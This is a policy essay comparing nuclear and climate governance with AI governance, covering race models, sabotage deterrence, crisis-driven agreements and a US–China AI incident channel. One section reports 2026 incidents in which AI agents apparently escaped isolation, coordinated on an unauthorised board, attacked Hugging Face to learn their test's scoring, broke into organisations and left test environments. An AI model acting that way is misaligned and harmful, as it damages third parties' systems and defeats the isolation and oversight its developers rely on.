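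The change is incomplete, however, because cheap solar panels do not replace the coal used in steelmaking or the fuel in long-distance aircraft, and a country can add solar power without closing its coal plants. The world burned a record amount of coal in 2024. CFCs came from a few dozen factories, and many CFC makers could sell the replacement. Most coal companies cannot switch to selling solar panels, so they have more reason to resist.

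### Race models of AI

As with nuclear weapons, AI has few leading powers, since the United States and China are well ahead of other countries. A government that slows its AI development may fear that a rival will gain a lasting military or economic lead, whereas a country that cuts emissions alone wastes some money.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this fear in "Racing to the Precipice" (2013). In their model, each team has a level of capability and chooses how careful to be, from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus care wins. If the winner's care is 0.7, there is a 30% chance of disaster for everyone.

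Suppose two teams both know that one is ahead by 0.2. If each regards a rival's victory as no better than disaster, the leader can set its level of care no higher than 0.2, because the other team would cut corners to overtake a more careful leader. The chance of disaster is then 80%. If the teams mind losing only half as much, the leader can double its care, and the chance of disaster falls to 60%. A larger lead also makes the race safer, as does not knowing each other's capabilities, because teams then have less reason to cut corners. This finding weakens the case for openness between rivals, though an agreement that lets them confirm each other's restraint is different from one that only reveals who is ahead.

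*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* describes a later model by Stafford and colleagues (2022) that combines the security fears of an arms race with the rewards of a patent race. In this model too, competition is especially dangerous when rivals are closely matched. The model also suggests that safety research can increase total risk if it encourages developers to release immature systems sooner.

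These models probably exaggerate how much of the benefit would go to a single winner. Most scholars in the review reject the term "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, because AI has uses throughout the economy. A country that comes second in developing a medical or industrial system can still benefit from it. The models are more relevant to military systems, or to a system that could speed up its own improvement and put its developer far ahead of rivals.

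### Deterring a rival's AI project

In "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that rival states can restrain each other without a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They expect that if one state tried to build AI far superior to humans, its rivals would sabotage the project, because they would fear that the state would dominate them or lose control of the AI and cause a disaster. The rivals would start with spies and cyberattacks and, if necessary, bomb data centres.

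*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a standoff in which states would sabotage any rival's rush for AI dominance. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Since each state would expect sabotage, none would gain much from such a rush. To make the arrangement more stable, the paper recommends that governments tell each other what would provoke an attack and build large data centres away from cities.

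The proposal's main attraction is that it could restrain even a leader who does not worry about AI accidents, provided that the leader expects the sabotage to work. But that condition is hard to meet. Unlike a missile attack, which is obvious, an important advance in AI may be a new algorithm that no satellite can see. Rivals would have to judge which training run was dangerous, and they might not know where all the chips were.

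A more basic objection is that AI deterrence would require a government to attack another nuclear power in peacetime, based on a forecast, whereas nuclear deterrence requires it to retaliate after an attack. In 1963 and 1964 American officials considered destroying China's nuclear facilities before its first test. President Johnson's government decided against it, even though China did not yet have a bomb with which to retaliate.

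The effects of sabotage may also not last. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded by expanding the secret programme that inspectors discovered ten years later. A state that expected attacks on its data centres could similarly hide them or spread the work among many sites. Another proposal in the review, by Baum and colleagues (2022), would instead use deterrence to protect important AI infrastructure, by threatening retaliation against anyone who attacks it. If governments adopted that policy, the threat of sabotage would be less believable.

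The threat of sabotage could still make leaders hesitate, and states may well interfere with each other's AI projects whatever theorists recommend. But the threat seems a poor basis for lasting restraint, because each side would have to guess how much progress the other would tolerate.

### Whether leaders expect the danger to reach them

Suppose two states are choosing whether to race for advanced AI. A state that races alone gains 10 and its rival loses 10. If both race, neither gains an advantage. Any race carries some risk of a catastrophe in which each state, including the winner, loses 100. The table shows one state's expected result when its leaders estimate that risk at 5% and at 20%.

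| What the two states do | Leaders expect a 5% risk | Leaders expect a 20% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| Only this state races | +5 | −10 |
| Only the rival races | −15 | −30 |
| Both race | −5 | −20 |

Leaders who expect a 5% risk will race whatever the rival does, although both states would be better off holding back. At 20%, they prefer to hold back if the rival does too, so they mainly need assurance that it will. Their preference changes at 10%, where the expected loss equals the prize. If they valued the prize at 30 instead of 10, they would hold back only if they believed the risk was above 30%.

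An agreement based on shared danger requires both governments to believe in the danger, so it depends on the less worried of the two leaders. If one side puts the risk at 5%, it will race to build transformative AI, and the other will then race too, even if it puts the risk at 20%.

The historical cases broadly fit this account. Stalin does not seem to have feared an arms race much in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb. Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), summarised in the same review, argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable. They doubt that major powers will agree on AI before sharing an idea of what a stable situation would look like. Reagan's officials supported the ozone treaty after concluding that Americans would die of skin cancer without it. Many leaders who negotiated over climate expected the worst harm to come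 later, often in other countries.

AI could follow either pattern. If leaders think of it mainly as a source of power, each will see the rival's system as the danger and will want to build their own faster. If they think their own system could escape control, winning the race would not protect them. The danger would then be global, as with climate change, but only a few states would have to hold back to avoid it, which is a more favourable situation than climate negotiators have had.

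Even then, nobody knows how capable a system must be before it becomes dangerous, and having only two main rivals does not change that. In the poker-chip game, the amount of uncertainty that players can tolerate depends on how much they would each lose and the cost of a chip, not on the number of players. Doubling the loss to €30 would double the tolerable range to about 32 chips. Leaders who feared losing everything might therefore hold back even if they were quite unsure where the danger begins, while those who expected only a damaging accident would be tempted to build one more model, since each step would probably be safe.

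## How crises sped up agreement

A disaster, or a narrow escape from one, can convince leaders within days that they urgently need an agreement they had thought unnecessary. Some of the quickest nuclear agreements followed such shocks, but one very large shock produced no agreement for years. The difference depended mostly on whether negotiators already had a workable proposal.

### Why a shock can shorten negotiation

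In the late 1970s the political scientist John Kingdon conducted 247 interviews in Washington to find out why governments take up some problems and ignore others. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he described three mostly independent streams: the problems people notice, the proposals specialists have drafted, and politics, such as elections and the public mood. Policy changes when the three come together, in what Kingdon called a policy window. Windows usually close quickly, so specialists rarely have time to invent a solution and instead offer one they have been promoting for years.

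Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) studies the events that open these windows, comparing earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States. Birkland defines these "focusing events" as sudden, fairly rare, and harmful or potentially harmful. They affect a particular place or group, and officials and the public learn of them at about the same time. After earthquakes, seismologists and engineers came to Congress with plans for reducing future damage. No comparable group of experts pressed for prevention after hurricanes, so Congress mostly discussed relief.

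Congress had tried for about fourteen years to pass a general law on liability for oil spills, but the House and Senate could not agree on whether the law should override stricter state laws. In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska. Those who wanted to override the state laws gave way, and the president signed the Oil Pollution Act seventeen months after the spill. Public attention had risen, the opposition had weakened, and Congress already had bills to work from.

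International agreements are harder, because the shock has to move several governments at once. The table gives four cases from the nuclear age.

| Shock | What followed | Time taken | Prepared beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castle Bravo test, 1 March 1954 | Halt to nuclear testing, November 1958 | 4 years 8 months | No draft treaty and no agreed way to monitor tests |
| Sputnik, 4 October 1957 | NATO decision to host American missiles, December 1957 | 11 weeks | Missiles in development since 1955 |
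| Cuban missile crisis, ended 28 October 1962 | Hotline agreement, 20 June 1963 | Under 8 months | Proposals from both governments |
| Chernobyl, 26 April 1986 | Two conventions on nuclear accidents, 26 September 1986 | 5 months | IAEA guidelines of 1984 and 1985 |

### Castle Bravo

Castle Bravo was an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected an explosion of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they misjudged how one form of lithium in the bomb would react. Fallout reached more than 200 Marshall Islanders and the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, which was outside the declared danger zone. The boat's radio operator died that September. A month after the test, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill agreement" on testing. More than 30 million Japanese eventually signed petitions against nuclear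 weapons.

Eisenhower's government considered a halt to testing that spring and rejected it in June. His advisers thought the United States would lose more from a halt than the Soviet Union would, and that nobody could be sure Moscow was not testing in secret. The shock had drawn attention to testing without weakening the main opponents of a halt. Nobody had an answer to the objection about monitoring, and scientists from both sides did not meet to work on one until 1958. Bravo did turn the test ban into a lasting public demand, which probably helped bring about the 1963 treaty, but the nine-year gap is too long to give Bravo most of the credit.

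### Cuba and the hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev had no quick way to write to each other. On 26 October 1962 Khrushchev sent a long letter suggesting that he would withdraw the Soviet missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. Washington needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode it. Before Kennedy had replied, Radio Moscow broadcast a second letter that also demanded the removal of American missiles from Turkey. The Soviet ambassador later recalled giving his urgent cables to a Western Union messenger on a bicycle.

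A direct line between Washington and Moscow had been proposed before the Cuban missile crisis. Jess Gorkin, a magazine editor, had campaigned for one since 1960. An American disarmament plan of April 1962 included faster communication between governments, and by that summer the Soviet plan contained a similar idea. But the Soviet government wanted to discuss it only as part of general disarmament. In April 1963 the Soviet delegation dropped that condition, and within eleven weeks the two governments had signed a memorandum setting up the line, which began working on 30 August. Fear from the crisis also helped to produce the Partial Test Ban Treaty that month.

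### Chernobyl and the duty to report

The reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced the accident only on 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. On 5 May the leaders of seven industrial democracies called for a treaty on reporting nuclear accidents, and on 14 May Gorbachev proposed an international reporting system. Government experts met in Vienna on 21 July and finished drafting two conventions on 15 August. The IAEA's members adopted both in September, and the one on notification took effect a month later.

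The experts could draw on existing guidelines. After a reactor partly melted down at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979, IAEA specialists had written guidelines on which accidents to report and how countries could help one another, but governments had kept them voluntary. The accident had released little radiation and harmed no neighbouring country, so governments had little reason to do more. Chernobyl contaminated much of Europe and embarrassed the Soviet government, which had the strongest habit of secrecy. Within months, governments turned much of the guidelines into law.

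The conventions also require little. A country must tell its neighbours about a release of radiation that could cross a border and affect their safety, but not if the accident involves nuclear weapons. A country asked for help need only say promptly whether it will provide any. Governments disagreed much more about the safety of reactors themselves, had no comparable draft on it, and did not adopt a convention on it until 1994.

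### Why climate change has had no such event

Global warming meets few of Birkland's conditions. It is gradual, and its visible effects are scattered across places and times. Scientists can rarely say that a particular storm or heatwave would have been impossible without it. A heatwave in 2003 killed about 70,000 people in Europe, and the following year Peter Stott and colleagues estimated that human influence had very likely at least doubled the chance of such a summer. This was a strong scientific result, but people could still attribute the heatwave to natural variation in the weather.

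Disasters of this kind also create demand for local remedies. After the 2003 deaths, France introduced heat warnings and checks on elderly people. These seem to have worked well, since about 4,000 fewer people died in a 2006 heatwave than researchers would have expected from earlier ones. Similarly, people in a flooded city want better flood defences, which protect them whether or not other countries cut their emissions. A global limit on emissions would work too slowly to help in the next heatwave or flood.

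The summer of 1988 was the nearest thing to a focusing event for climate. A severe drought had damaged American crops, and James Hansen testified to the Senate about global warming on a day of extreme heat. Governments created the IPCC within five months, but UN agencies had been planning it since the previous year. No comparable plan existed for limiting emissions. The ozone hole was easier to use politically because it had one cause and the industry responsible was fairly small.

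### Sputnik and the rush to build missiles

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry nuclear warheads across continents. Many Americans concluded that their country was losing a race. The response closely followed Kingdon's account, in that a single shock advanced many existing proposals. The armed services already had missile projects, and scientists had been asking for more money for research and education. In December 1957 NATO agreed to accept American intermediate-range missiles. In February 1958 the Pentagon approved development of a new intercontinental missile, the Minuteman. Congress created the space agency NASA that July and passed a large education law in September.

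Some of the NATO missiles went to Turkey, where they were one of Khrushchev's grievances in 1962, and in that sense the response to one crisis helped to cause the next. Kennedy secretly agreed to remove them as part of the settlement.

Sputnik suggested that the Soviet Union had gained an advantage, while Chernobyl suggested that an accident in one country could hurt everyone nearby. Much of the reaction to Sputnik was warlike, but it also brought in the science advisers who favoured a test ban. Whether a shock produces restraint depends partly on which proposals are ready, and a government in a race usually has many ready proposals for speeding up.

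### The AI incidents of 2026

In 2026 several AI companies found that their agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, had entered other people's systems. In the best-documented case, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. The research organisation METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to learn how their test's scoring program worked.

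On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that OpenAI later acknowledged other intrusions, including one into an Australian government data portal. Google and Meta also disclosed that models had left their test environments and reached the internet without permission. A September essay in *Foreign Affairs*, which the Azerbaijani outlet Minval carried in Russian translation, discusses these disclosures.

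The incidents were sudden and some did harm, but they do not fit Birkland's definition very well. The public learned about them after officials and companies did, in some cases months later, and there was no damaged place to photograph.

### Investigations and a voluntary accord

The American response had begun within weeks. On 26 August, OpenAI, METR and the safety group Redwood Research published reports on the Hugging Face attack. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI, according to Axios's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating the main AI companies. But Axios reported that the commission had started before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack, so the attack cannot have caused that investigation, though it may have increased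 political support for it.

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is Trump's preferred term for AI. The accord calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported, but nobody can enforce it in court.

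The accord came eleven weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, so the shock probably sped up agreement. It had less effect on the opponents of regulation. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) describes how Trump's officials had spent the week of the UN General Assembly criticising AI companies for "doomerism" and rejecting proposals for global governance. The companies and the White House could both accept self-policing without settling whether the government should regulate.

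### What Washington and Beijing agreed

The plan for a US–China channel also drew on earlier work. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, who had taken part in the unofficial Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, published proposals shortly before the September summit (The Straits Times, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*). Jiang wanted a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries could not use the same term for different practices. Sisson thought only humans should be able to launch AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems.

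The weekend before the summit, Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. The American side proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security (Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). These might include a rogue AI system detected anywhere in the world, or an action by one country's system that the other could mistake for an attack (Tom's Hardware, *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*).

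On 25 September, ten weeks after the Hugging Face disclosure, Trump and Xi agreed to establish the channel. The incidents were probably not the only reason, since Xi's visit gave officials a deadline and an occasion to announce something. Trump immediately set limits, saying that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that a country in the lead does not "open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

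When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they do not seem to have settled how the channel would work. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes an agreement in principle to explore a notification mechanism, which is weaker than the September promise to establish one, and says its scope and operation are still unclear. The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting mentions no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Three days before the meeting, Washington had tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, and Beijing had threatened countermeasures.

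The only addition was the understanding on military decisions that Bessent described the next day. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, he also said that the two countries' competition for AI supremacy would not affect the understanding. Neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it, and they still have to decide which operations count as major, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out. The two presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

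### The AI channel and the 1963 hotline

The 1963 hotline was a teleprinter link, not the "red telephone" to which commentators often compare the AI channel. It used text because written messages gave leaders time to think and made translation mistakes less likely. Washington wrote in English and Moscow in Russian. Operators tested the line every hour, and the two leaders first used it in a crisis in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours.

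| | 1963 hotline | US–China AI channel |
|---|---|---|
| Form of agreement | Signed memorandum with a technical annex | Statements after a summit |
| Who is at each end | The two heads of government, through staffed terminals | Not announced |
| When to use it | "In time of emergency", with no definition | For "incidents", with no definition |
| Who first knows what has happened | Usually the government or its armed forces | Usually a private company |
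| Time from agreement to operation | 10 weeks | Not operating by the Shenzhen meeting, 8 weeks later |

Stephen Wu, an investment fund manager quoted in The Straits Times, asked whether an "incident" would mean a stolen model, an intrusion using AI or a market crash. The hotline agreement did not define an emergency either, and the hotline worked. It needed no definition because leaders could choose when to use it. A duty to notify does need one, because officials have to know when it applies. The superpowers accepted such a duty in 1971, eight years after the hotline agreement, when each promised to tell the other immediately about any unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon. If the AI channel is for warnings as well as conversation, it will need a definition more like that one.

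The definition chosen could easily exclude the events that prompted the channel. California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but loss of control over a model counts as one only if it causes death or injury. The Hugging Face attack would probably not have met that test.

Al-Sayed prefers a different precedent, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1987. Their staff work around the clock, exchanging formatted notices about missile launches, inspections and other treaty business. She thinks drafting similar notices for AI would force governments to work out who reports what. But governments send nuclear notices about their own actions, while the most advanced AI belongs to companies that share information with Washington largely by choice. She argues that the model is pointless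 unless those companies are regulated.

The dates of the Hugging Face attack support her argument. OpenAI did not work out until 20 July, a week after the attack had ended, that its agents were probably responsible. If the target had been a Chinese power company, the US government could not have given Beijing a truthful explanation during that week, however good the channel between them. At Chernobyl, the authorities knew about the explosion within hours and kept quiet, so a duty to report dealt with most of the problem. A channel for AI would also depend on companies detecting what their systems are doing and telling their government quickly.

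A crisis line also needs someone to answer it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The September summit produced a promise to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between the two armed forces, which may help. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments should talk regularly before a crisis, as Moscow and Washington did by testing their line every hour. Lonergan classes the channel as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that reduces misunderstanding without limiting what either side builds. Even a well-run channel would therefore not restrain AI development.

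### Whether AI rules must wait for a disaster

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress towards global AI governance may be politically possible only after a crisis, because only a crisis would make the consequences of inaction too serious to ignore. The *Foreign Affairs* essay partly agrees. It describes the incidents so far as ambiguous, remote from most people's lives and not very damaging, so they are unlikely to sustain political pressure for lasting oversight. AI has had nothing like the bombings of 1945. But the essay argues that the world cannot wait for such an event, a conclusion that Digi24's Romanian summary, *„Norocul se poate epuiza”*, also reports.

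History does not support the strongest version of the Chatham House claim. SALT I, the ozone framework treaty of 1985 and the 1992 climate convention did not immediately follow a sudden disaster. But all three took years of preparation, and the two environmental treaties set no binding limits, so the claim is more plausible if it is limited to rapid progress. A crisis also seems to help most with small agreements. The Cuban missile crisis and Chernobyl quickly led to agreements on communication. The partial test ban did restrict testing and came soon after the Cuban crisis, but negotiators had been working on a ban for years.

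The *Foreign Affairs* essay is probably right about sustained pressure. The incidents were serious enough to produce an accord and a promised channel within eleven weeks, faster than the response to the Cuban missile crisis or Chernobyl. But both promises were easy to make and had little substance. By November, Trump was telling Asia-Pacific leaders that he opposed global rules that could stifle AI, and the channel had apparently made little progress.

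A larger disaster might change that, but it could also make agreement harder. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model in January 2025, the American investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment", and the usual conclusion in Washington was that American companies should move faster. An AI system that crippled hospitals in the country that built it might have an effect like Chernobyl's. But if it crippled a rival country's hospitals, the victims would at first have trouble telling an accident from an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, raises this problem for AI agents that enter sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure.

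Preparation is therefore useful even if nobody can predict the crisis. In 1986 the experts in Vienna could start from guidelines that governments had declined to make binding a year or two earlier. The closest equivalent for AI would be an agreed list of reportable incidents, a deadline for companies to report them to their own governments, and a named office in each country to receive the other's warnings. None of these requires either country to slow its AI development, so officials could draft them while their leaders still disagree on most other issues.

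## What the two efforts achieved, and how much was luck

The world has about a sixth as many nuclear warheads as it had in 1986, while its greenhouse gas emissions are about 50% higher than in 1990. Nuclear treaties may deserve only part of the credit for the fall in warheads, and emissions might have risen more without climate treaties, so these figures alone don't show that nuclear governance has worked and climate governance has failed.

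| Measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear warheads | About 70,000 in 1986 | About 12,200 in January 2025 |
| States with nuclear weapons | 15 to 25 in the 1970s (Kennedy's fear in 1963) | 9 |
| Greenhouse gas emissions per year | About 38 billion tonnes in 1990 | 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025 |
| Projected warming by 2100 | 3–3.5°C when governments adopted the Paris Agreement | 2.8°C under current policies, 2.6°C if governments keep their pledges |

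The warhead totals are estimates from the Federation of American Scientists for 1986 and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute for 2025. They include retired warheads waiting for dismantlement. Russia and the United States hold about 87% of the total, according to Tuổi Trẻ's *Nga cảnh báo thế giới bước vào thời kỳ nguy hiểm*. China has more than 600 warheads, as Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, and its arsenal is growing.

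The emissions figures convert other gases into the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming. The 1990 figure comes from the IPCC, and the 2025 figure comes from the UN Environment Programme's (UNEP) latest Emissions Gap Report, which Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) summarises. Emissions grew by 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 and have grown by 0.8% a year since 2016. The 2025 total was slightly below the 2024 total, but the difference is too small to show whether emissions have peaked.

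Projected warming has fallen by between 0.2°C and 0.9°C since Paris, depending on which figures one compares, and some of that drop reflects changes in method. The earlier range was 3–3.5°C (Tạp chí Môi trường, *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*). UNEP's current projections are 2.8°C and 2.6°C (Mail & Guardian, *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target*, 2026).

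### Why the number of warheads fell

The INF Treaty and START I required the superpowers to destroy missiles, launchers and bombers, but not the warheads they carried. Many of the largest reductions happened outside the treaties. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. Neither waited to negotiate, partly because the Soviet Union was breaking up and its weapons might end up in the wrong hands. Under a 1993 agreement, the United States bought 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from Russian weapons, enough for about 20,000 warheads, and used it as fuel in power stations.

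Britain and France also cut their arsenals by roughly half after the Cold War, although no treaty limited them. This suggests that better relations would have reduced the American and Soviet arsenals even without treaties. The treaties probably had more effect on how far the reductions went and how long they lasted than on whether they happened. For three decades, Washington and Moscow kept their deployed long-range warheads in line with the limits in START I and its successors, and inspectors could confirm that neither side was preparing to reverse the cuts.

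### How much the Non-Proliferation Treaty prevented

Kennedy was describing how many countries might be able to build nuclear weapons, not predicting how many would. About thirty countries have considered building them, and ten have built them, including South Africa, which later dismantled its six bombs. At the end of the 1970s about seven countries had nuclear weapons, fewer than half of Kennedy's lower figure.

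The Non-Proliferation Treaty's effect is difficult to isolate because governments with no interest in the bomb had the least reason to stay out, so members may have rarely tried to build weapons even without it. "Do Arms Control Treaties Work?" (Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, 2016) compared members with non-members that were similar in several ways, including how readily they accepted international commitments, which it estimated from their record of joining other treaties. Members were still significantly less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

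This is better evidence than a count of members that kept their promise, but it has weaknesses. A government can like treaties in general and still want a bomb, and its record on fishing or human rights treaties will not reveal that. Nearly every country eventually joined, so the comparison depends heavily on a few holdouts and on the years before other countries signed. The method could also understate the treaty's effect, since a country may give up its nuclear plans because its neighbours have joined, even before it signs.

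American pressure is another explanation. In the 1970s the United States persuaded South Korea to give up a French plant for extracting plutonium, and it stopped similar work in Taiwan. Both governments relied on American military protection. But the treaty made such pressure easier to apply, because Washington could point to the other government's promise and to inspectors who could check it. Treaty membership alone did not always stop governments without such a protector. Iraq and Libya sought nuclear weapons while they were members, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

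The treaty probably reduced the number of nuclear states, but nobody can say by how many. Crediting it with the whole difference between the actual nine and the twenty-five Kennedy warned of would greatly exaggerate its effect.

### What Kyoto and Paris changed

Almost every country with a Kyoto target met it. Of the 36 countries that took full part in the first period, only nine emitted more than their limits, and they covered the excess by buying allowances or credits. Much of this was luck. Industry in the former Soviet bloc had collapsed before the treaty existed, and the 2008 financial crisis cut emissions elsewhere during the first period.

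Economists have tried to estimate what the emissions would have been without the treaty:

- Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr (2012) found that Kyoto targets reduced countries' domestic emissions by about 7%. To deal with the fact that greener countries were keener to join, they used membership of the International Criminal Court to predict which countries would accept a target. Joining the court should reflect a general liking for treaties and have no direct effect on emissions.
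- Nada Maamoun (2019) built a comparison for the Kyoto countries from the emissions of countries without targets. She also found a reduction of about 7%, for the years 2005 to 2012.
- Christian Almer and Ralph Winkler (2017) used a related method, building a separate comparison for each of 15 countries, and found very little evidence of any effect.

Even the 7% figure overstates the benefit to the atmosphere. When Aichele and Felbermayr also counted the emissions from making each country's imports, the reduction disappeared, because countries with targets were importing more goods whose production caused emissions abroad. Even if the 7% is right and no emissions moved abroad, the effect on world emissions was less than 2%, because countries with targets produced only about a quarter of the total.

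There is no comparable estimate for the Paris Agreement. Nearly every country joined at about the same time, so researchers have no useful group of non-members to compare with the members. Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025) reports UNEP's claim that the agreement played a key role in lowering warming projections. That may be true, but the projections would have fallen anyway as solar panels and batteries became cheaper.

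The 2026 Emissions Gap Report finds that climate policies have cut emissions in many places, according to The Brussels Times' *‘Overshoot is not surrender’* (2026). But the effects are uneven. Annika Stechemesser and colleagues (2024) examined about 1,500 policies in 41 countries and found 63 cases in which emissions fell sharply after a policy change, by a total of between 0.6 and 1.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. The successes usually combined several measures, such as a carbon price with regulations. Governments chose these policies themselves, and the study does not show how many they adopted because of the Paris Agreement.

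Governments strengthening their policies to match their pledges would be more direct evidence. According to the Mail & Guardian, the gap between policies and pledges appeared to narrow in the 2026 report, but mainly because UNEP stopped counting the American pledge after the United States left the agreement. Excluding the effect of that accounting change, there was little overall progress.

New pledges have not improved the outlook much either. The *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) projected warming of 2.3–2.5°C if governments kept their pledges and said the new ones had "barely moved the needle". A year later the projection was 2.6°C. Anne Olhoff, one of the report's authors, attributed the increase to the American withdrawal and to upward revisions of past emissions, according to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026). If governments fully kept their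 pledges, emissions would fall by 11–15% between 2025 and 2035, but keeping the breach of 1.5°C as small as possible requires a 45% cut.

The Paris Agreement has probably lowered emissions somewhat by making governments publish targets that businesses and courts could then use. The evidence is too weak to credit it with preventing any particular fraction of a degree of warming.

### A review of 224 studies

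Treaties in other fields raise similar doubts. For their 2022 review, "International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects", Steven Hoffman and colleagues collected 224 quantitative studies of treaties on trade, finance, the environment, human rights, humanitarian questions, the sea and security, and combined the results of the 82 they judged higher quality.

Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. The review also compared design features that negotiators control, such as monitoring and enforcement. Only enforcement mechanisms seemed able to make the other kinds of treaty more effective. Treaties that worked seemed to do so more by changing expectations of acceptable behaviour than by slowly changing domestic law.

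These findings fit much of the climate record. Kyoto had weak penalties and Paris has none, whereas the successful ozone treaty restricted trade with countries that had not joined. But the review's conclusion is broader than its evidence. Governments choose which treaties to join, and few studies can fully correct for that. An average can also hide a treaty that worked very well among many that did not.

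Statistical comparisons also work poorly for some of the most important nuclear agreements. SALT I and the INF Treaty each began with two parties, and there was no other pair of superpowers to compare them with. Comparing members with non-members also misses any benefit that both groups receive. It couldn't measure how much the test ban reduced people's exposure to fallout, because the air became cleaner in countries that never signed too. The review is a good reason to doubt that a treaty will work merely because many governments have signed it, but it shows little about whether an inspected limit between two rivals can work.

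### Three near misses

The most important nuclear outcome is that no country has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. There have been many near misses, events that could have led to nuclear use or another catastrophe but did not, and historians know some of them well.

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the US Navy used small explosive charges to try to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, later said that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, believed a war might have started and ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be aboard, helped to calm him. In Arkhipov's account, the danger came after B-59 had surfaced. An American aircraft flew over with blinding searchlights and opened fire. Savitsky could have thought he was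 under attack and instinctively ordered an emergency dive before it became clear that the aircraft was firing past the submarine.

On 9 November 1979 computers at the American air defence headquarters in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighter aircraft and the president's emergency command plane took off, though the president was not aboard. Officers checked the warning satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. Data from a simulated attack had entered the live warning system.

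On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning satellite reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. Relations between the two countries were very bad because Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, doubted that a real attack would begin with five missiles and reported the warning as a false alarm before he could be sure. The satellite had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for rocket flames.

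The risk of war in these events is easy to overstate. Petrov could not have launched anything, and his superiors might have waited for ground radar to confirm the attack. The accounts of B-59 depend on memories recorded decades later and contradict each other. But the near misses show that people had to respond to equipment failures and misunderstandings with very little time to decide, and they might have decided differently. Dean Acheson, who had advised Kennedy during the Cuban crisis, later credited "plain dumb luck" for its peaceful end.

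### What eighty years of survival prove

If each year carries the same independent risk *p* of nuclear war, the chance of avoiding one for 80 years is (1 − *p*)^80. The last column shows how many times more likely 80 years without nuclear war would be at a yearly risk of 0.1% than at the risk in that row.

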